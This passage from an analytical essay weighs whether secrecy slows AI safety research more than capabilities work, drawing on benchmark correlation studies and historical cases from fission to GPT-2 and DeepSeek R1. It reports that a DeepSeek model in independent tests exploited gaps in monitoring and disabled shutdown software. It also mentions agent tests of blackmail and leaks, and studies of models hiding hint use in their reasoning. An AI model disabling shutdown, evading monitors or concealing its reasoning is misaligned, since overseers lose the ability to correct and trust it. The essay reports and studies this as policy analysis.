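| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. The correlation could depend as much on the choice of measure as on the subject. For example, two common measures of calibration had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%.

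Ren and colleagues compared finished models, so a high correlation mainly shows that a company can raise the score by building a more capable model, not that safety papers speed up capabilities. The study also left out interpretability and backdoors, which had no well-established benchmarks. But it shows how a safety exemption could fail, because someone who wanted to publish a general improvement could point to a rising score on a safety test.

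*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same pattern in newer models. It ran 53 models on 17 capability tests and 39 safety tests, and excluded eight of these 56 tests from the main analysis because their rankings of the models were uninformative or unreliable. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same property. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models from both before and after October 2024.

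In one bias test, for example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, so better reasoning can raise the score without reducing bias. But Desai and colleagues also found that tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones too often, measured something distinct from capability. The format of a test also mattered, sometimes more than its subject, so some of the overlap between safety and capability scores may come from how the researchers asked and scored the questions.

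Tests of AI agents give a less consistent picture. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used two knowledge tests to measure the general ability of about 20 models. Ability had a correlation of 60% with success at ordinary tasks, but only 8% with resistance to jailbreaks and −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, the two safety correlations changed to 34% and −16%, so neither is very stable.

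A funder or regulator could still use such correlations as a rough filter. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes a fund that would support only projects whose correlation with capability is below a set limit. This would exclude some obvious cases of safetywashing, but the correlation describes a test and doesn't capture everything a new method can do. For example, a defence against jailbreaks might pass the filter and still contain a training trick that improves models in general.

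A result can be dangerous to publish even if it has a low correlation with capabilities. Jailbreak research is among the easiest kinds of safety research to distinguish from capabilities work, but attackers can learn how to use a new jailbreak from a paper about it. An exemption designed only to avoid speeding up capabilities would still allow that paper to be published.

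## What does the record of restricted publication show?

Secrecy has often kept a result from well-equipped rivals for only a few months or years, and has done more harm to people who needed the result but couldn't produce it themselves. This suggests that general secrecy would slow safety work by a larger fraction (s) than capabilities research (k). The evidence is weak, because none of the cases provides a measurement of both fractions. Secrecy looks best when it covers one dangerous result and defenders can protect themselves without knowing the details.

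### Fission papers, 1939 to 1946

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish measurements of how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits. Two German chemists had just discovered this splitting, called nuclear fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, in March and April. Within days of the April paper, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives.

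A second attempt to restrict publication worked better. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. That year Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. The journals kept the original submission dates so that authors didn't lose credit. The first papers on plutonium, submitted in early 1941, were not published until 1946.

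Withholding one result may have greatly affected the German nuclear project. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish this. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a higher absorption, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. A published American figure might have exposed his mistake. Historians disagree about how much difference the secrecy made, since German officials also thought that pure graphite would cost too much.

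Stopping publication also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. The Soviet Union learned far more from spies. It tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

The physicists who held back their papers lost fairly little, because many of them joined the wartime project and could share results there. Safety researchers outside the leading AI companies would have no equivalent place to share theirs.

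### Secret patents in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) studies a much larger group of people whose work became secret. During the war, the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders on subjects such as radar, synthetic materials and cryptography. An order stopped examination of a patent application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so most had lasted five years or less.

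The orders fell more heavily on some technical classes than on others, so Gross could examine how companies' patenting changed in the classes where they had received orders. Companies moved away from those classes, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the secrecy ended. The orders also hindered commercial use of the hidden inventions and later inventions that would have built on them. But they do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

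This is the best historical evidence that keeping a result secret harms the work that depends on it, because it covers thousands of inventions rather than one famous episode. It applies only loosely to AI safety. A company may have left an affected class because it couldn't sell its inventions there, even if its engineers knew everything they needed. It is also hard to tell how much the orders slowed enemy engineers, which would be the nearest equivalent of k.

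### Cryptography papers, 1977 to 1981

In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, wrote to the IEEE to warn that publishing papers on cryptography might violate arms export law. He wrote as a private citizen, but universities took the letter seriously. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford followed legal advice and presented two graduate students' work himself to protect them. At MIT, the inventors of the RSA encryption method stopped mailing copies of their paper for some months. In 1978 the government also imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one by a professor in Milwaukee, but withdrew both within months after protests.

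The dispute ended in a compromise in 1981, when a panel recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. A delay of a few months did little harm to either side. The academic field kept growing throughout the dispute, and RSA went on to protect much of the internet.

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same method in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. But the MIT group found it independently in 1977, so the secrecy delayed the public version by about four years.

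In 1974, IBM engineers designing a cipher that later became an American standard knew of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their own design against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. In the meantime, Japanese engineers had designed a cipher called FEAL, apparently without knowing of the attack, and it was easy to break. The 16 years of secrecy probably held back some attackers, but they also left outside designers building ciphers that insiders could have told them were weak. A university group that builds AI safeguards without seeing a company's private research is in much the same position as those designers.

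### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper explaining the general method behind GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model because it was worried about uses such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

The delay hardly affected anyone with enough computing power to train their own model. In August two young researchers from Brown University released a model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. The same month, Nvidia announced a similar model more than five times as large.

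Research on defences depended more on access to models. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) introduced Grover, a model that could both write fake news and detect it. Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. People who want to detect a model's text may therefore need the model, or something very like it. OpenAI partly solved this problem by giving four research groups early access.

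In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

### Closed companies and an open rival

OpenAI said it delayed GPT-2 as a precaution for the public. Companies now also withhold methods to stay ahead of competitors. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. One employee said the company had stopped two papers, one that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than rivals and one on weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. If the employee was right, a policy meant to protect commercial secrets also held back safety research.

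Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that disclosure has fallen more widely. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about matters such as training data, computing power and risks. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may be due to changes in the questions and the companies covered.

This secrecy has not kept Chinese companies far behind. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, but kept the details private and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper explaining how it had rewarded correct answers. Moonshot AI described a similar method the same day, so at least two Chinese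 companies had developed reasoning models without the details OpenAI withheld.

The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed models, so if American companies published all their methods, Chinese companies could gain at most about three months before they caught up. The small gap doesn't show that secrets are worthless, because Chinese developers can partly get around them by training on American models' answers. The true gap is also longer if American companies have better models that they haven't released.

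DeepSeek's openness also helped safety researchers in the United States. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models' written reasoning mentioned using them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that R1 mentioned the hints in 39% of the cases where it used them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. The researchers could include R1 because it shows its reasoning, and an outsider couldn't have run the same test on o1.

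### What algorithmic progress does to the value of a secret

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. If that is right, a published method would help rivals more than if progress came mostly from buying more chips, because they would still need the chips. Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Kaplan and others, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Anthropic has not published which algorithms each model used or how much each one helped.

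On that account, keeping methods secret gives a company a larger advantage than it seems to. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every six months, a six-month embargo would force rivals to use twice as much computing power as the company that kept the secret. This rate is invented, but the advantage does grow with the speed of algorithmic progress.

It is less clear which secrets matter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If that holds for the leading companies, a rule that kept papers on model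 design secret would not cover data, the larger source of progress.

But Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help very little in small models and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger.

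Methods that help large models much more than small ones are probably the best candidates for secrecy. A rival with few chips might try one on a small model, see almost no gain and give up, so a paper reporting the full-scale result would help that rival a great deal. A small safety group would lose little if the paper stayed private, because it couldn't train a model of that size anyway.

Training with less computing power also raises a problem for international agreements. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal to publish all algorithmic advances while monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous models need less computing power than Plan A's designers assumed, someone could use the published algorithms to train them on unmonitored clusters. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones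 may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The exchange is informed speculation, but the risk it describes is a real drawback of openness and grows as algorithms improve.

Secrecy about computing power has also made it harder to set legal thresholds. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a frontier model. McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimated how much computing power Claude needed, so legislators and researchers had little way of knowing that some of the most capable models might fall below the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to a tenth of that level.

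### When the hidden evidence is about safety

The clearest evidence that restricted publication harms safety comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models and has read confidential versions of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than someone who read only that version would believe.

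Anthropic had a safety reason for at least some of its omissions. Its public report leaves out specific weaknesses in the monitoring system so that they don't end up in search engines or in the training data of future models, which might learn to exploit them.

Competition explains other gaps in the published record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence mattered to safety because it concerned how fast capabilities were growing, so the company couldn't easily publish the safety part and withhold the rest.

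In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what was important in the private version but missing from the public wording, which was that the central estimate was just below two and the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

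Redactions have mattered less in other reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR wrote that the companies had hidden nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few omissions it pointed out. That report dealt with a different subject, agents escaping control, so the contrast doesn't prove that companies have become more secretive.

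Confidential reviews reduce the harm of secrecy because someone outside the company sees the evidence. But the October review relied on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. Giving a few American reviewers special access also does not directly help researchers in China.

Companies can also publish measurements without the methods behind them. In late 2026, first OpenAI and then Anthropic published curves of their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. The curves let outsiders follow progress without learning how to copy it, but they don't show gains from reinforcement learning, which has become an important part of training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside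 frontier labs* adds three measures, including how much of the company's research AI now does. For now, outsiders mostly have to trust the company's figures.

### Open weights, unpublished tests

Many Chinese companies publish weights and methods but not safety results, the reverse of what Bostrom hoped for. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and nine of those had results by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

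The companies may have tested many of these models privately, and Chinese rules require some testing before a public chatbot can launch. The count of 857 probably includes many minor versions that nobody would test separately. Without a matching count for American companies, the figure doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less. The review by Röttger and colleagues, which found results for just over half of releases, covered only leading models.

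Missing results do less damage when outsiders can run the tests themselves. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model and found stronger controls than in earlier versions. But the model could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

### A secret with a ready-made defence

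On 5 December 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had made the discovery separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings, which they said was to protect the public. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

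They did publish what defenders most need to know, which is that newer "post-quantum" standards don't share the weaknesses. People in any country can switch to those standards without understanding the attack. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. The designers of FEAL couldn't do this, because nobody had told them that their kind of cipher needed replacing.

The secret may not last until everyone has switched. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could do the same, and the statement includes a warning that "American labs are not the only research labs". Other researchers can also infer from the announcement that there is something to find, much as Flyorov did from the missing fission papers. The companies withheld the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't use the gap between them to help estimate how soon the next one might come.

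Vague warnings also cause harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which conflicting statements about the findings unsettled markets.

### Is s above or below k?

The table gives a rough judgement of each case. "Rivals" are those the secrecy might have slowed, and "dependents" are those who needed the result for defence, safety or later research.

| What was secret | Delay before others had it | Effect on rivals | Effect on dependents | Leans towards |
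|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results | Up to about five years | Possibly large in Germany, smaller in the Soviet Union | Small for those inside the project | s below k |
| Wartime patents | Up to about five years for most | Unknown | Lasting shift away from affected fields | Unclear |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years | Probably large | Large for outside cipher designers | Unclear |
| Full GPT-2 model | Six months | Close to none | Small | s slightly above k |
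| Training method of o1 | Four months | Small | Moderate, since its reasoning was hidden too | s above k |
| Anthropic's redacted evidence | Still secret | Unknown | Outsiders can't check key claims | s above k |
| Cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 | Still secret | Unknown | Small so far | s below k |

The cases that favour secrecy mostly involved a narrow set of results, and the people who needed those results could share them privately or use another defence. Broader commercial secrecy has done worse, because it hides evidence about safety while competitors catch up within months. So s is probably above k for general restrictions on AI research, but could well be below it for a few carefully chosen results.

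The record is weak evidence of how well secrecy works. A secret that is still kept can appear in the table only if someone has announced that it exists, so the record makes secrecy look less effective than it is. The AI cases are also few and recent, and the older cases come from fields that had no exact equivalent of safety work.

A more serious problem is that most of these cases show how soon a follower caught up, while k depends on how much secrecy slows the companies at the front. Nobody has measured how much effort those companies waste on rediscovering each other's results. In a model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, progress is proportional to

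(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If rediscovery wasted a fifth of both, progress would be 20% slower, so k would be 20% and could exceed s.
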